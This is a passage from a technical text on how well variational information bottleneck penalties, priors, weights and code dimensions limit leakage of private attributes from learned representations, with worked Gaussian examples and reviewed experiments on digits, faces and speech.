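P(z|x) / Q(z) = P(z|x) / P(z) × P(z) / Q(z)

Taking logarithms and averaging over photographs and codes gives

average divergence = I(X;Z) + D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

The last term measures the mismatch between the actual distribution of codes and the prior. It cannot be negative, so the average divergence is at least I(X;Z), whichever prior the designer picks. The bound applies to the population average, and the penalty for a single photograph may be higher or lower than I(X;Z).

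A one-coordinate code shows how large the mismatch can be. Suppose that the means μ follow a standard normal distribution across photographs, and that σ² is always 0.25. Then multiply or divide every code by ten, noise included:

| Code | I(X;Z) in bits | Mismatch in bits | Average divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.16 | 0.02 | 1.18 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 1.16 | 85.96 | 87.12 |
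| Divided by 10 | 1.16 | 2.45 | 3.61 |

An attacker can undo the multiplication, so all three codes leak the same amount, even though their penalties differ by a factor of more than 70. A low penalty therefore shows that a code leaks little, but a high penalty is no evidence that it leaks much.

Reversibly transforming the code does not change its mutual information with the input. Amjad and Geiger consider this a weakness for classification, because it means I(X;Z) does not favour codes that a simple classifier can read or that withstand small disturbances. They argue that methods such as VIB succeed because of the added noise and the replacement objective, and that the bottleneck principle itself contributes little. For privacy, the invariance is desirable, because scrambling a code reversibly does not make it safer. The divergence lacks this invariance, so part of its pressure on the encoder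 reshapes the codes without making them more private.

The two bounds in the VIB loss also combine into a limit on the redundant information, which is I(X;Z) − I(U;Z). The first term has an upper bound and the second a lower bound, so

I(X;Z|U) ≤ average divergence + average prediction error − H(U)

with everything in the same unit. In the example of the coloured digits, the code had 3.5 bits about the image and 3.2 bits about the digit. Suppose that the designer, who cannot see these values, measures an average divergence of 3.7 bits and a prediction error of 0.12 bits. The redundant information is then at most 3.7 + 0.12 − 3.32 = 0.5 bits. The true value is 0.3 bits, and the difference raises the limit on an attacker's accuracy from 65% to 74%.

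### Choosing the prior

The best prior is the actual distribution of codes, which makes the mismatch zero. On a training set, this is the average of the encoder's distributions for all the inputs. Computing it at every step takes a lot of computation, and Razeghi and colleagues warn that matching the training set perfectly may lead to overfitting. The bound could then look tight on the training photographs but be much looser on those of new users. They also warn that a very simple prior can produce poor representations, because the encoder has to fit its codes into a shape that may not suit the task.

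Several priors fall between these extremes. In the table above, a Gaussian prior with an adjustable variance would bring the penalty down to 1.16 bits in every row. Razeghi and colleagues describe mixtures of a few Gaussians, with weights learned during training. Another option averages the encoder's distributions for a few artificial inputs, which are adjusted during training along with the network. A more flexible prior tightens the bound on a given encoder's leakage but does not reduce the leakage itself. It also means that less of the penalty comes from failing to match an arbitrary shape.

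Atashin and colleagues keep the standard normal prior and estimate the mismatch by training a classifier to distinguish real codes from random draws from the prior. If c(z) is the classifier's probability that z is a real code, the mismatch is approximately the average of ln(c(z)/(1 − c(z))) over real codes. This method, called the density-ratio trick, avoids modelling either distribution. They also train the encoder against the classifier to make its codes look more like draws from the prior, which tightens the bound.

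Subtracting the estimated mismatch from the average divergence gives an estimate of I(X;Z), but this estimate is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, because it comes out too low if the classifier overestimates the mismatch. A designer who needs a limit on leakage should use the average divergence without the subtraction.

### Upper bounds from a batch of codes

Some methods avoid choosing a prior by comparing the codes in a batch. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, use the average of the encoder's distributions for all the other inputs in the batch as the prior for each input. On average over batches, this gives an upper bound on I(X;Z). Including the input itself in the average gives a lower bound instead, so the designer can use both to bracket the true value. The lower bound cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 6.6 bits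 for 100 inputs.

*Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* uses the divergences between pairs of inputs. For a set of n inputs, its bound is

I(X;Z) ≤ −(1/n) Σᵢ ln [(1/n) Σⱼ exp(−D(P(Z|xᵢ) ‖ P(Z|xⱼ)))]

If all inputs have the same code distribution, every divergence is zero and so is the bound. If all the distributions are far apart, only the terms with i = j remain and the bound is ln n. According to the paper, this bound should be closer to the true mutual information than the VIB penalty is. The paper also reports better performance than VIB on several real datasets. The bound requires n² comparisons per batch, while VIB requires n.

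The formula treats the n inputs as the entire population, so it cannot return more than log₂ n bits and can understate leakage. With 128 photographs, it returns at most 7 bits, even if the code contains 20 bits about photographs in general. The upper bound of Poole and colleagues avoids this ceiling by leaving out the input itself.

### Why pushing down a lower bound proves nothing

Many privacy methods instead use a lower bound on the leakage. In adversarial training, the designer trains an attacker network to predict a chosen private attribute S from the code Z, while training the encoder to make the attacker fail. Öztürk and colleagues proved that H(S) minus the attacker's log loss is a lower bound on I(S;Z). The encoder therefore minimises a lower bound, which may fall to zero while the leakage remains unchanged.

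Suppose S has two equally likely values, and the code consists of two coordinates that are each +1 or −1 at random. They have the same sign for one value of S and opposite signs for the other. An attacker using logistic regression, which classifies by a weighted sum of the coordinates, can do no better than predict 50% for everyone. Its log loss is 1 bit, so the estimated leakage is zero. But an attacker who multiplies the two coordinates infers S correctly every time, so the true leakage is 1 bit. Training the encoder against logistic regression would therefore give this code no leakage penalty.

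Razeghi and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the lower bound may not minimise the possible leakage, so they also derive an upper bound. They start from the exact equation I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S). They replace the first term with the average divergence, and bound the second with a decoder that tries to rebuild the photograph from the code and the private attribute. A more accurate reconstruction lowers the bound. Training needs labels for S, and the bound contains the unknown entropy H(X|S). Because this entropy is constant, the encoder can still learn to reduce the bound, but nobody can say how many bits of leakage the bound allows.

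The same problem arises when a designer penalises an estimate of I(X;Z) that comes from below. *MINE* (2018), short for mutual information neural estimation, trains a network T on pairs of inputs and codes. Some pairs belong together, and in others the code comes from a different input. For any bounded function T,

I(X;Z) ≥ E[T(x,z)] over matching pairs − ln E[exp T(x,z)] over shuffled pairs

Training T to tell the two kinds of pair apart raises the right-hand side towards the true value. *MINE* used the estimate as the bottleneck penalty in the digit experiment of Alemi and colleagues. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adopted it for robots that learn from demonstrations. In face recognition, *Deep Privacy Funnel Model* (2024) describes it as a way to measure mutual information whose accuracy depends on the network's capacity and on how well training converges. If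 T fails to learn a pattern that links photographs to codes, the penalty does not include that pattern.

In practice, the estimate is not even a reliable lower bound. Poole and colleagues point out that replacing the expectations with averages over a finite sample gives a number that may be above or below the true mutual information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, explain that very rare pairs can dominate the average of exp T, and a sample will usually miss them. They also found an error in the *MINE* paper's proof that a moderate number of samples is enough.

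A theorem limits every method that estimates a lower bound on mutual information from samples alone. If the bound holds with 99% confidence for every distribution, then with N samples the method will almost never return more than 2 ln N + 5 nats. For 200,000 photographs, this is about 42 bits, so a code that contains hundreds of bits about each photograph would look far less informative than it is.

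This limit does not apply to the VIB penalty, because computing the penalty does not require learning a distribution from samples. The designer knows the formula for P(z|x) and has chosen Q(z), so only the average over photographs requires data. I(S;Z) cannot be computed this way, because P(z|s) is an average over all photographs of people with attribute s.

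## The weight on the penalty

The weight β does not appear in any of the limits on leakage. It affects privacy only through the encoder that training produces, so a designer needs to know how much information about the photograph the code will contain at a given β. That amount depends mostly on how well the photograph determines the task attribute.

### Two conventions

In the objective I(U;Z) − β I(X;Z), β is the number of bits about the task that Z must gain to offset one extra bit about the input. It is dimensionless if both terms are measured in the same unit. The VIB loss follows the same convention, so a larger β means stronger compression.

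Many papers attach the multiplier to the task term instead, as Tishby and colleagues did, so their β is the reciprocal of the β used here. For example, a β of 3.25 in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) is 0.31 here.

This conversion does not work if the penalty itself is different. *Distributed Deep Variational Approach for Privacy-preserving Data Release* (Alsulaimawi and Liu, 2026) penalises information about one named attribute and multiplies the task's prediction error by β, so an attacker's AUC rose from 0.512 to 0.814 as β increased from 0.1 to 8.

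The divergence formula sums one term per coordinate of the code, but a program may average the terms instead, which divides the penalty by the number of coordinates. With 256 coordinates, a β of 0.256 in that program has the same effect as a β of 0.001 in the formula.

### When the input determines the task attribute

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, studied tasks in which U is a function of X, so that each input has exactly one correct label. Most training sets for classification have this property, if only because each photograph appears once, with one label. For these tasks, every β strictly between 0 and 1 has the same ideal optimum. The proof takes one line:

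I(U;Z) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(U;Z) ≤ (1 − β) H(U)

The first step holds because the code cannot contain more information about the task than about the input. The second holds because the code's information about the task cannot exceed the task's entropy. A code that copies the label has I(X;Z) = I(U;Z) = H(U), so it reaches the maximum.

Any other code that reaches the maximum must satisfy both inequalities with equality. The first equality means that the redundant information is zero, and the second means that the code identifies the label. For the smile detector, a β of 0.01 and a β of 0.99 therefore both lead to a code that reveals only the smile, which leaks 0.231 bits about the mouth.

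At β = 0, any code that identifies the label is optimal, no matter how much else it reveals. At β = 1, any code without redundant information is optimal, including an empty one. When β is above 1, only an empty code is optimal.

A graph of the most task information that a code can contain at each level of information complexity shows why. When U is a function of X, the graph rises in a straight line, one task bit per input bit, until it reaches H(U), and is flat from there. The optimum for a given β is the point beyond which another input bit would add less than β bits of task information. When β is between 0 and 1, every input bit on the rising line adds more than β and every input bit on the flat part adds less, so the optimum is always the corner where the two parts meet.

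A designer who wants the corner benefits from this, because the exact choice of β does not matter. But one who would accept a less accurate smile detector in return for less leakage cannot use β to get it. Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the penalty:

maximise I(U;Z) − β I(X;Z)²

One more bit about the input now adds about 2β I(X;Z) to the penalty, so the increase per bit is larger when the code already contains more information. For ten equally likely digits, the best code contains 1/(2β) bits, up to the 3.32 bits that identify the digit. A β of 0.25 gives 2 bits and a β of 0.5 gives 1 bit. This β is measured per squared bit, so its value depends on the unit of information.

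*The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2019) shows that other convex functions of I(X;Z) can also serve as the penalty. When the shape of the graph is known, it also gives the exact multiplier for any desired complexity, so a single training run replaces a series at different weights. Alemi and colleagues had originally motivated the bottleneck similarly, as a search for the most informative code with I(X;Z) below a fixed limit. A fixed limit suits privacy better than a weighted penalty does, because the bounds on leakage depend on I(X;Z).

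Neither remedy determines how the encoder gives up task information. In an example from Kolchinsky and colleagues, the code copies the label with some probability and otherwise shows a fixed symbol. Suppose the smile detector's code copies the label half the time and is blank otherwise. The code contains half a bit of information and leaks 0.115 bits about the mouth on average, but the half of users whose labels are copied are as exposed as before.

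Another encoder could report whether each user is smiling, with 11% of the reports wrong. Its code also contains half a bit of information, all of it about the smile, and it leaks 0.14 bits about the mouth. The squared objective gives the two codes the same value.

### What trained networks do

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the theory on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their code had two coordinates with added Gaussian noise, and they used the penalty from *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, which compares the inputs in a batch. With the ordinary, unsquared penalty, they found only three kinds of code:

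- At β = 0, the code contained about 8 nats, or 11.5 bits, about the image and identified the digit almost perfectly.
- At any positive β up to about 0.45, it contained about 3.3 bits and still identified the digit. The images of each digit formed a compact cluster.
- At higher β, all the clusters merged into one and the code was empty.

The first step is the important one for privacy, because even a small weight removed about 8 bits of redundant information without hurting the task, at least on the training images. The final collapse should have come at β = 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute the difference to practical details of training, such as a restricted family of encoders and an objective that gradient descent may not fully optimise. With the squared penalty, a β of 0.05 gave ten clusters, 0.2 gave six, 0.5 gave three and 2 gave one.

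Other networks respond to β more gradually. One cause is uncertainty in the labels. If people disagree about a faint smile, the photograph determines only the probability of the label "smiling", and the graph of task information can bend smoothly instead of turning a corner. Different values of β then select different points on the bend. But Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that slight uncertainty has little effect. If the labels are within ε of being determined, all the optima lie within a distance of order −ε log ε of the corner.

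The VIB penalty is another cause, because it overestimates I(X;Z) by an amount that depends on the code. Take a one-coordinate code for a balanced yes-or-no task, with mean +m for "yes" and −m for "no" and noise of standard deviation σ. The accuracy depends only on the ratio k = m/σ. If the encoder chooses the scale of the code to minimise the divergence from the standard normal prior, the divergence is ½ log₂(1 + k²) bits:

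| k = m/σ | Task accuracy | Divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 1.16 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1.66 |
| 4 | 99.997% | 2.04 |

Each of these codes contains at most 1 bit of information, none of it redundant. Yet raising accuracy from 97.7% to 99.9% adds half a bit of divergence, so a higher β leads the encoder to a smaller k. If the divergence fell from 2.04 to 1.16 bits, the code would only have become a slightly noisier report of the task attribute, though a designer might think it had become more private by 0.88 bits.

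The encoder's capacity also matters. Wu and colleagues point out that a network cannot distinguish classes that overlap from classes it is too small to separate. They trained encoders with 128 and 512 units per hidden layer to tell zeros from ones, and the smaller encoder started to learn only under weaker compression. In split inference, the few layers on the phone may be unable to isolate the smile. The code must then include whatever features the server's layers need to detect it, and some of those features may also describe the rest of the face.

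The response to β may look gradual but consist of many small steps. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, found that prediction accuracy jumped suddenly as they weakened the compression, and that each jump marked the point where the network began to learn new classes. A designer who raises β should therefore check the accuracy for each class, since the representation may lose one class while the others hardly change.

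### The weight at which the code becomes empty

When labels are noisy, even the optimal code can be empty at a β well below 1. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with images of zeros and ones, flipping each label with a probability of 20%. The network learned nothing for β above 0.31, and its accuracy on the true labels rose sharply once β fell below that.

They also derive a formula for the threshold under this kind of noise. For two equally common classes and a flip probability q, it reduces to (1 − 2q)². With 20% of labels flipped, the formula gives 0.36, close to the 0.31 they observed. With 40% flipped, it gives 0.04. They report that the threshold can be around 0.002 in very noisy data.

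The threshold depends on more than the amount of noise. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, Wu and colleagues again corrupted the labels with 20% noise, but their method predicted a threshold of 0.954, and the experiment matched it. According to their analysis, the threshold depends on the group of inputs that stands out most, which is a large group whose labels are predictable and uncommon elsewhere. The code becomes non-empty by recognising this group.

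Another theorem in the paper bounds the threshold using the maximum correlation of X and U, which is the highest correlation between any function of the input and any function of the task attribute. The threshold is at least the square of this correlation, so the ideal code cannot be empty at any weight below that square. In the example of flipped labels, the maximum correlation is 0.6, and its square is the 0.36 from the formula.

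Training can go wrong at a lower β than the one at which the theory predicts an empty code. Song and Shmatikov found that their networks sometimes failed to converge when β was high.

### A Gaussian example

For jointly Gaussian variables, the best code can be calculated at every level of compression, from a detailed code to an empty one. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, proved that this code is a set of weighted sums of the inputs with Gaussian noise added. As compression weakens, the sums enter the code one at a time, each at its own threshold.

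Suppose the input consists of two independent standard normal variables, A and B. The task is to predict two other variables, one correlated 0.9 with A and the other correlated 0.5 with B. A private attribute S has a correlation of 0.8 with B. Given A and B, the task variables and S are independent.

The code then has one component for A and one for B. Let D be a component's noise share, the fraction of its variance that is noise. The component contains −½ log₂ D bits about its input. If ρ is the correlation between the input and the task variable, the component also contains −½ log₂(1 − ρ²(1 − D)) bits about the task. A slight reduction in the noise adds task bits and input bits in the ratio

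ρ²D / (1 − ρ² + ρ²D)

For a component that is all noise, D is 1 and the ratio is ρ². It falls towards zero as the component becomes more precise, so each further input bit buys less. The best encoder reduces the noise until the ratio equals the price β, which gives

D = β(1 − ρ²) / (ρ²(1 − β))

If β is ρ² or more, even the first input bit adds more penalty than benefit, so the code omits the component. The thresholds are therefore 0.81 for A and 0.25 for B.

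The formula for the task information also gives the leakage about S, with 0.8 in place of ρ and B's noise share in place of D. At β = 0.1, B's noise share is one third, so an attacker can predict 0.64 × ⅔ = 43% of the variance of S, and the leakage is −½ log₂(1 − 0.43) = 0.40 bits. Without a penalty, the code could contain all 1.41 bits of task information in the inputs.

| β | Information complexity in bits | Leakage about S in bits | Share of S's variance an attacker can predict | Task information lost in bits |
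|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0.74 | 64% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 6.88 | 0.70 | 62% | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 3.42 | 0.40 | 43% | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 2.25 | 0.13 | 16% | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 1.84 | 0 | 0% | 0.42 |

In this example, varying β does change the code gradually, because the inputs do not determine the task variables. Setting β = 0.01 reduces the code's complexity from unlimited to under 7 bits, but leakage falls by only about 5%. At β = 0.25 the leakage is zero, but the code also loses almost a third of the task information. Half of that loss comes from noise in the component for A, which is unrelated to S.

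In this example, the penalty removes B first because B is less useful for the task, regardless of how sensitive the information it reveals is. Suppose a second private attribute has a correlation of 0.8 with A. At β = 0.25, the code leaks nothing about the first attribute but still leaks 0.64 bits about the second. At β = 0.5 it leaks 0.49 bits about the second, and this leakage reaches zero only at β = 0.81, when the code is empty. An input unrelated to the task has a threshold of zero, so the ideal code omits it at every positive β.

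A designer who did not know S could not have proved that the code was safe. At β = 0.25, the code contains 1.84 bits about the inputs and 0.99 bits about the task, so 0.85 bits are redundant. The task variables alone reveal 0.13 bits about S. The sharper bound on leakage is therefore 0.97 bits, more than the inputs themselves reveal about S, although the true leakage is zero. All the redundant bits describe A, but the bound counts them as leakage because they could have described something private.

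Thresholds can be very low when the task is hard to predict. In one example from Chechik and colleagues, the inputs explain only 5% of the variance of the task variable, so the best code is empty for any β above 0.05. In the example with A and B, a weight of 0.05 would leave most of the private information intact.

### Weights in published models

Designers who use VIB for better predictions usually choose weights far below these thresholds. *EIB-Net* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-generated images, uses a weight of 0.001 and describes it as a commonly adopted default. The detector's accuracy on validation images was 97.17% at that weight and 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points lower at weights ten times larger or smaller. In the Gaussian example, a β of 0.001 would reduce the leakage about S by only half a percent.

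The same penalty weight, β, can have a much stronger effect in another model. *WaterVIB* (2026) uses the penalty in recovering hidden watermarks from images altered by generative AI. The share of wrongly recovered bits fell from 20.93% without a penalty to 11.59% at β = 0.00015. Above β = 0.0002, the error rate rose sharply because the penalty began to remove the watermark itself.

A weight copied from another paper is therefore a poor guide to how private a code will be. Neither of these two studies measures leakage, and the weight with the best accuracy may not be high enough to stop an attacker. A designer has to train at several weights and measure the average divergence, the task accuracy and how often attacks succeed at each one.

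### The experiments of *Variational Leakage*

Atashin and colleagues ran such a comparison for private attributes that the designer had not anticipated. They trained encoders with weights up to 1 and attacked the resulting codes, which had 8 or 64 coordinates. Two of their experiments used the digits in three colours, with colour as the private attribute. The colours were equally common in the first, while in the second half of the digits were red, a third blue and a sixth green. A third experiment swapped the roles, so that the code had to reveal the colour and the attacker tried to infer the digit.

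The CelebA experiments used codes with 64 or 128 coordinates and pairs of correlated attributes. In one experiment, the task was to recognise gender and the attacker tried to infer whether the person wore heavy makeup. In another, the task was to detect a smile and the private attribute was a slightly open mouth.

Training began with a warm-up of the encoder and the task decoder. The main phase then repeated five steps. The first trained the encoder and decoder on the VIB loss. The next two trained a classifier to distinguish real codes from samples of the prior, and trained the encoder to fool it. In the last two, the decoder received samples of the prior instead of codes, and a second classifier checked whether its outputs looked like real task labels.

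The weight β also multiplies the losses in the second and third steps. A higher β therefore increases both the penalty on the divergence and the pressure on the codes to match the prior, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

Atashin and colleagues varied how much of the dataset the attacker could train on, since an attacker with few labelled examples may fail even when the code leaks the private attribute. They also estimated I(S;Z) and I(U;Z) with the method from *MINE*, using a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Because such a network can miss patterns, an estimate near zero does not prove that the leakage is small.

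As β increased, information complexity and leakage both fell. With the coloured digits, the encoder could keep the same task accuracy while leaking less about the private attribute. Codes with fewer coordinates also leaked less. The paper presents these results as curves and has no table of values, so it gives better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

The result for the digits partly conflicts with the ideal theory. An image almost completely determines its digit, so every β strictly between 0 and 1 should lead to a code that reveals the digit and nothing about the colour. If a higher β still reduces the leakage, training at the lower β must have left redundant information in the code. The weight then matters because training is imperfect, and the right value has to come from experiments.

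The three versions of the digit experiment have different baselines. Guessing without the code succeeds 33% of the time when the colours are balanced, 50% when half the digits are red, and 10% in the swapped version.

Swapping the roles also makes the ceiling I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) more useful. A code that identifies one of three equally common colours needs only 1.58 bits, less than half of what it takes to identify a digit. By Fano's inequality, an attacker with a 1.58-bit code could name the digit at most 72% of the time, whatever the bits described. If the code contains only the colour, the attacker can do no better than guess.

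On CelebA, the task and private attributes are correlated, so leakage cannot fall to zero while the task still works. When the task is to detect a smile and the private attribute is an open mouth, an attacker who knows only whether the person is smiling can guess the private attribute with 77.5% accuracy. Raising β can push the best attacker's accuracy below that level only by making the smile detector worse.

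## The dimension of the code

Besides raising β, a designer can restrict a code by giving it fewer coordinates. Atashin and colleagues found that smaller codes leaked less, but the number of coordinates d limits leakage in bits only if the code also has noise, finite precision or a finite set of symbols.

### Dimension and capacity

Without noise, a single coordinate can hold unlimited detail about the input, so narrowing a deterministic layer from 64 units to one need not remove any information.

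Noise changes this. Suppose a coordinate has a total variance of 1, of which σ² is Gaussian noise. Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so the coordinate contains at most

½ log₂(1/σ²) bits

about the input. At σ² = 0.5 this is half a bit, so eight such coordinates contain at most 4 bits and 64 contain at most 32. But one coordinate with σ² = 1/256 can also contain 4 bits. A designer who reduces d from eight to one and lets the noise shrink this much has not lowered the limit at all.

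If the two codes follow the standard normal prior, their average VIB penalty is the same. The average divergence is 0.5 bits for each of the eight noisy coordinates, or 4 bits in total, and 4 bits for the single precise coordinate.

Rounding also makes the capacity finite. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) studies attempts to recover the text given to a language model that several computers run together. It inserts a narrow layer with r coordinates, each between −B and B and rounded to a precision of ε, and bounds the information in the layer by

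r log₂(2B/ε)

From this, the paper concludes that a narrower layer gives a stronger privacy guarantee. This holds only if the range and the precision stay fixed, and even then the guarantee may rule nothing out. With B = 1 and ε = 1/256, each coordinate can contain 9 bits. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits. For a long text, the paper's limit on the chance of recovering all of it is then about 60% with one coordinate per token and more than 100% with two.

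Ordinary computer arithmetic is more precise than this. A single 32-bit number can take over four billion values, enough to give each of CelebA's 202,599 photographs its own.

### Codes made of symbols

An encoder can also choose its code from a fixed list of K symbols, called a codebook. The entropy of a choice among K symbols is at most log₂ K bits, so the code cannot contain more information than that about the input. This limit does not depend on β, on how well training went or on the attacker's skill.

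A deterministic encoder with two equally common symbols always releases one bit. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) reduces this by adding randomness. Its encoder picks one of two symbols, then releases that symbol with probability p and the other one otherwise. This caps the information released at 1 − h(p) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. The cap is 0.5 bits at p = 0.89 and 0.19 bits at p = 0.75.

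Champion, Jouvet and Larcher (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Speech Representation Learning using Vector Quantization*, tested how the size of a codebook affects leakage. They trained speech recognisers whose code at each moment was a vector with 256 coordinates, and replaced each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. They varied only the number of entries, so d stayed at 256.

The attacker had to decide whether two recordings came from the same speaker. Its equal error rate is its error rate at the setting where it accepts pairs from different speakers at the same rate as it rejects pairs from the same speaker. Random guessing gives 50%. The word error rate measures how badly the recogniser transcribes the standard test recordings.

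| Symbols in the codebook | Cap per symbol in bits | Attacker's equal error rate (women / men) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No codebook | none | 9.3% / 4.2% | 5.8% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 17.9% / 18.3% | 7.2% |
| 256 | 8 | 19.2% / 19.6% | 7.6% |
| 48 | 5.6 | 22.0% / 22.6% | 8.7% |
| 16 | 4 | 30.0% / 32.4% | 15.9% |

For male speakers, introducing a codebook of 1,024 symbols accounted for half of the total increase in the attacker's error. Shrinking the codebook to 48 symbols increased the attacker's error by about four percentage points, and the last step to 16 nearly doubled the word error rate.

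Even with only 16 possible symbols, the attacker did much better than chance, because a recording produces a long sequence of symbols and the cap applies to each one. A hundred symbols, each capped at 4 bits, can contain up to 400 bits in total.

*Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) measured how much of such a cap one system uses. Mimi turns speech into symbols, and its first codebook has 2,048 of them, so each symbol can carry at most 11 bits. Across speakers reading the same sentence, the paper found an average entropy of 3.79 bits per position for one sentence and 4.30 bits for another. Since everybody read the same words, these figures are also upper limits on what one symbol at a known position reveals about the speaker.

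The gap between 4 and 11 bits is partly an artefact of the small sample. The first sentence had 58 speakers, and the entropy measured from 58 observations cannot exceed log₂ 58 = 5.86 bits. That is also enough to identify any one of these speakers, while the sentence's 42 symbols have a combined cap of 462 bits.

The encoder affects how much a small codebook raises the word error rate. Champion, Jouvet and Larcher (2022), in *Are disentangled representations all you need to build speaker anonymization systems?*, used the codebook's symbols to generate speech in a different voice. With their original encoder, a codebook of 64 symbols increased the attacker's equal error rate from 10.8% to 30.0%, but the word error rate rose from 19.1% to 29.1%. When they built the encoder on a large pretrained speech model, a codebook of 48 symbols increased the attacker's equal error rate from 12.1% to 28.0%,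 while the word error rate rose only from 7.8% to 10.0%.

Their system also passed on the speaker's pitch outside the codebook, so the cap on the symbols did not limit what the pitch revealed. Adding noise to the pitch increased the attacker's error further, to 40.8%, with almost no effect on the words.

*PairAlign* (2026), which produces shorter sequences of audio symbols, also made speakers harder to identify in its tests. The paper calls this "an empirical operating-point effect, not a privacy guarantee". The method's training objective has no term that limits information about the speaker, and the attacks it was tested against used only which symbols occurred, alone or in runs of two or three.

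### Coordinates that the penalty switches off

A continuous code may use far fewer coordinates than its designer provides. A coordinate adds nothing to the divergence if its mean is 0 and its variance 1 for every input. Such a coordinate is pure noise, so neither the task decoder nor an attacker can learn anything about the input from it. Training favours this state whenever the coordinate would reduce the prediction error by less than β times its divergence.

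Most evidence on such inactive coordinates comes from variational autoencoders, which use the same penalty but have a decoder that rebuilds the input instead of predicting a task attribute. In *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* (2017), only 30 of the 50 coordinates in a model of handwritten digits were active at a penalty weight of 1, and more became active at lower weights. In *Epitomic Variational Graph Autoencoder* (2020), only one of the 16 coordinates in a model of network data contained information, and the other 15 produced noise.

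Dai, Zhu and Wipf (2018), in *Compressing Neural Networks using the Variational Information Bottleneck*, use this effect to make networks smaller. Their penalty concentrates useful information in some neurons and shuts off the others, which the designer can then delete.

The penalty weight β and the dimension d are therefore partial substitutes. If 30 of 50 coordinates are active, raising d to 100 may only add noise. Lowering β when d is 10 can make the ten coordinates more precise, but it cannot activate an eleventh.

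A coordinate that becomes inactive tends to stay inactive, even when the model could use it. *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* calls it almost impossible to bring one back. In *Estimating the Value-at-Risk by Temporal VAE* (2021), which models financial returns, all the coordinates became inactive at the start of training. The paper attributes this to a signal in the returns that was too weak for the network to learn before the penalty dominated training. A designer who compares several values of β should therefore train each model from scratch, since a model that has already lost coordinates may not recover them when β is lowered.

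The number of active coordinates is a poor measure of how many bits a code carries. Activity is usually measured by the variance of a coordinate's mean μ across inputs, and *Estimating the Value-at-Risk by Temporal VAE* counts a coordinate as inactive if this variance is below 0.01. At that threshold, a coordinate carries at most 0.007 bits if the noise has variance 1, but it can carry 3.3 bits if the noise has variance 0.0001. The coordinate's divergence distinguishes the two cases, since it is almost zero in the first and about 5.9 bits in the second.

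### When fewer coordinates help

The Gaussian example with inputs A and B shows the effect a small d can have by itself. The task variables had correlations of 0.9 with A and 0.5 with B, and the private attribute S was correlated only with B, at 0.8.

The ideal code encodes A first and adds a second coordinate, for B, only after it holds 1.84 bits about A. Below that capacity, a second coordinate would stay empty even if the designer provided one. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde, 2025) plots these transitions for a case with three coordinates. Codes with too few coordinates follow the ideal curve up to a transition and then level off, however much capacity they get.

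Now suppose the designer allows only one coordinate and requires a linear encoder, so the code is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Chechik and colleagues proved that the best such code keeps only the most task-relevant direction, which here is A. The code then leaks nothing about S at any β.

In this example, limiting the dimension works better than the penalty. With two coordinates, β had to rise to 0.25 before the leakage about S reached zero, and the code then lost 0.42 bits about the task. With one coordinate and almost no noise, the code loses only the 0.21 bits that B would have contributed.

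This protection depends on what the private attribute S correlates with. If its correlation of 0.8 is with A instead, the one-coordinate code leaks up to 0.74 bits about S, as much as the inputs contain. The designer cannot know which case applies without knowing S.

It also depends on the encoder being linear. A flexible network with one precise coordinate could write A in the odd decimal places and B in the even ones, and the server could recover both. Encoders for photographs are not linear, so a small d may make them more likely to discard features but does not guarantee it.

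### The Gaussian Privacy Protector

Alsulaimawi and Liu varied the dimension in a system they call the Gaussian Privacy Protector. Its encoder produces a noisy Gaussian code, as in VIB, but its loss has three parts:

β × task error − attacker's error + 0.01 × divergence

The middle term is adversarial and concerns one named private attribute. A larger β favours the task over privacy.

The main experiments used pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. The task attribute was the sum of the two digits, from 0 to 18, and the private attribute was whether the sum was even. After training, the study trained a fresh attacker, a network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, on the finished codes. With β at 1, it obtained these results:

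| Code dimension d | Task AUC | Attacker's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.934 | 0.508 |
| 80 | 0.968 | 0.517 |
| 120 | 0.978 | 0.531 |
| 160 | 0.981 | 0.563 |
| 200 | 0.984 | 0.612 |

Beyond 120 coordinates, task performance improved little while the attacker's improved quickly. The differences at the top of the table are less certain, because the attacker's AUC had a standard deviation of 0.012 over ten runs at d = 120, more than the difference in AUC between 40 and 80 coordinates.

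Alsulaimawi and Liu attribute the trend to capacity, since a smaller code has less room for information about the private attribute. They did not report the divergence, so readers cannot tell how many bits the codes contained. Another possible explanation is that the attacker used in training had a fixed size and may have missed more of the private information as the codes grew.

Changing β had a larger effect. With d at 120, raising β from 0.1 to 8 increased the task AUC from 0.892 to 0.987 and the attacker's AUC from 0.512 to 0.814. The divergence term's weight stayed at 0.01, so its weight relative to the task error fell from 0.1 to 0.00125. The change in β therefore weakened both the adversarial term and the compression.

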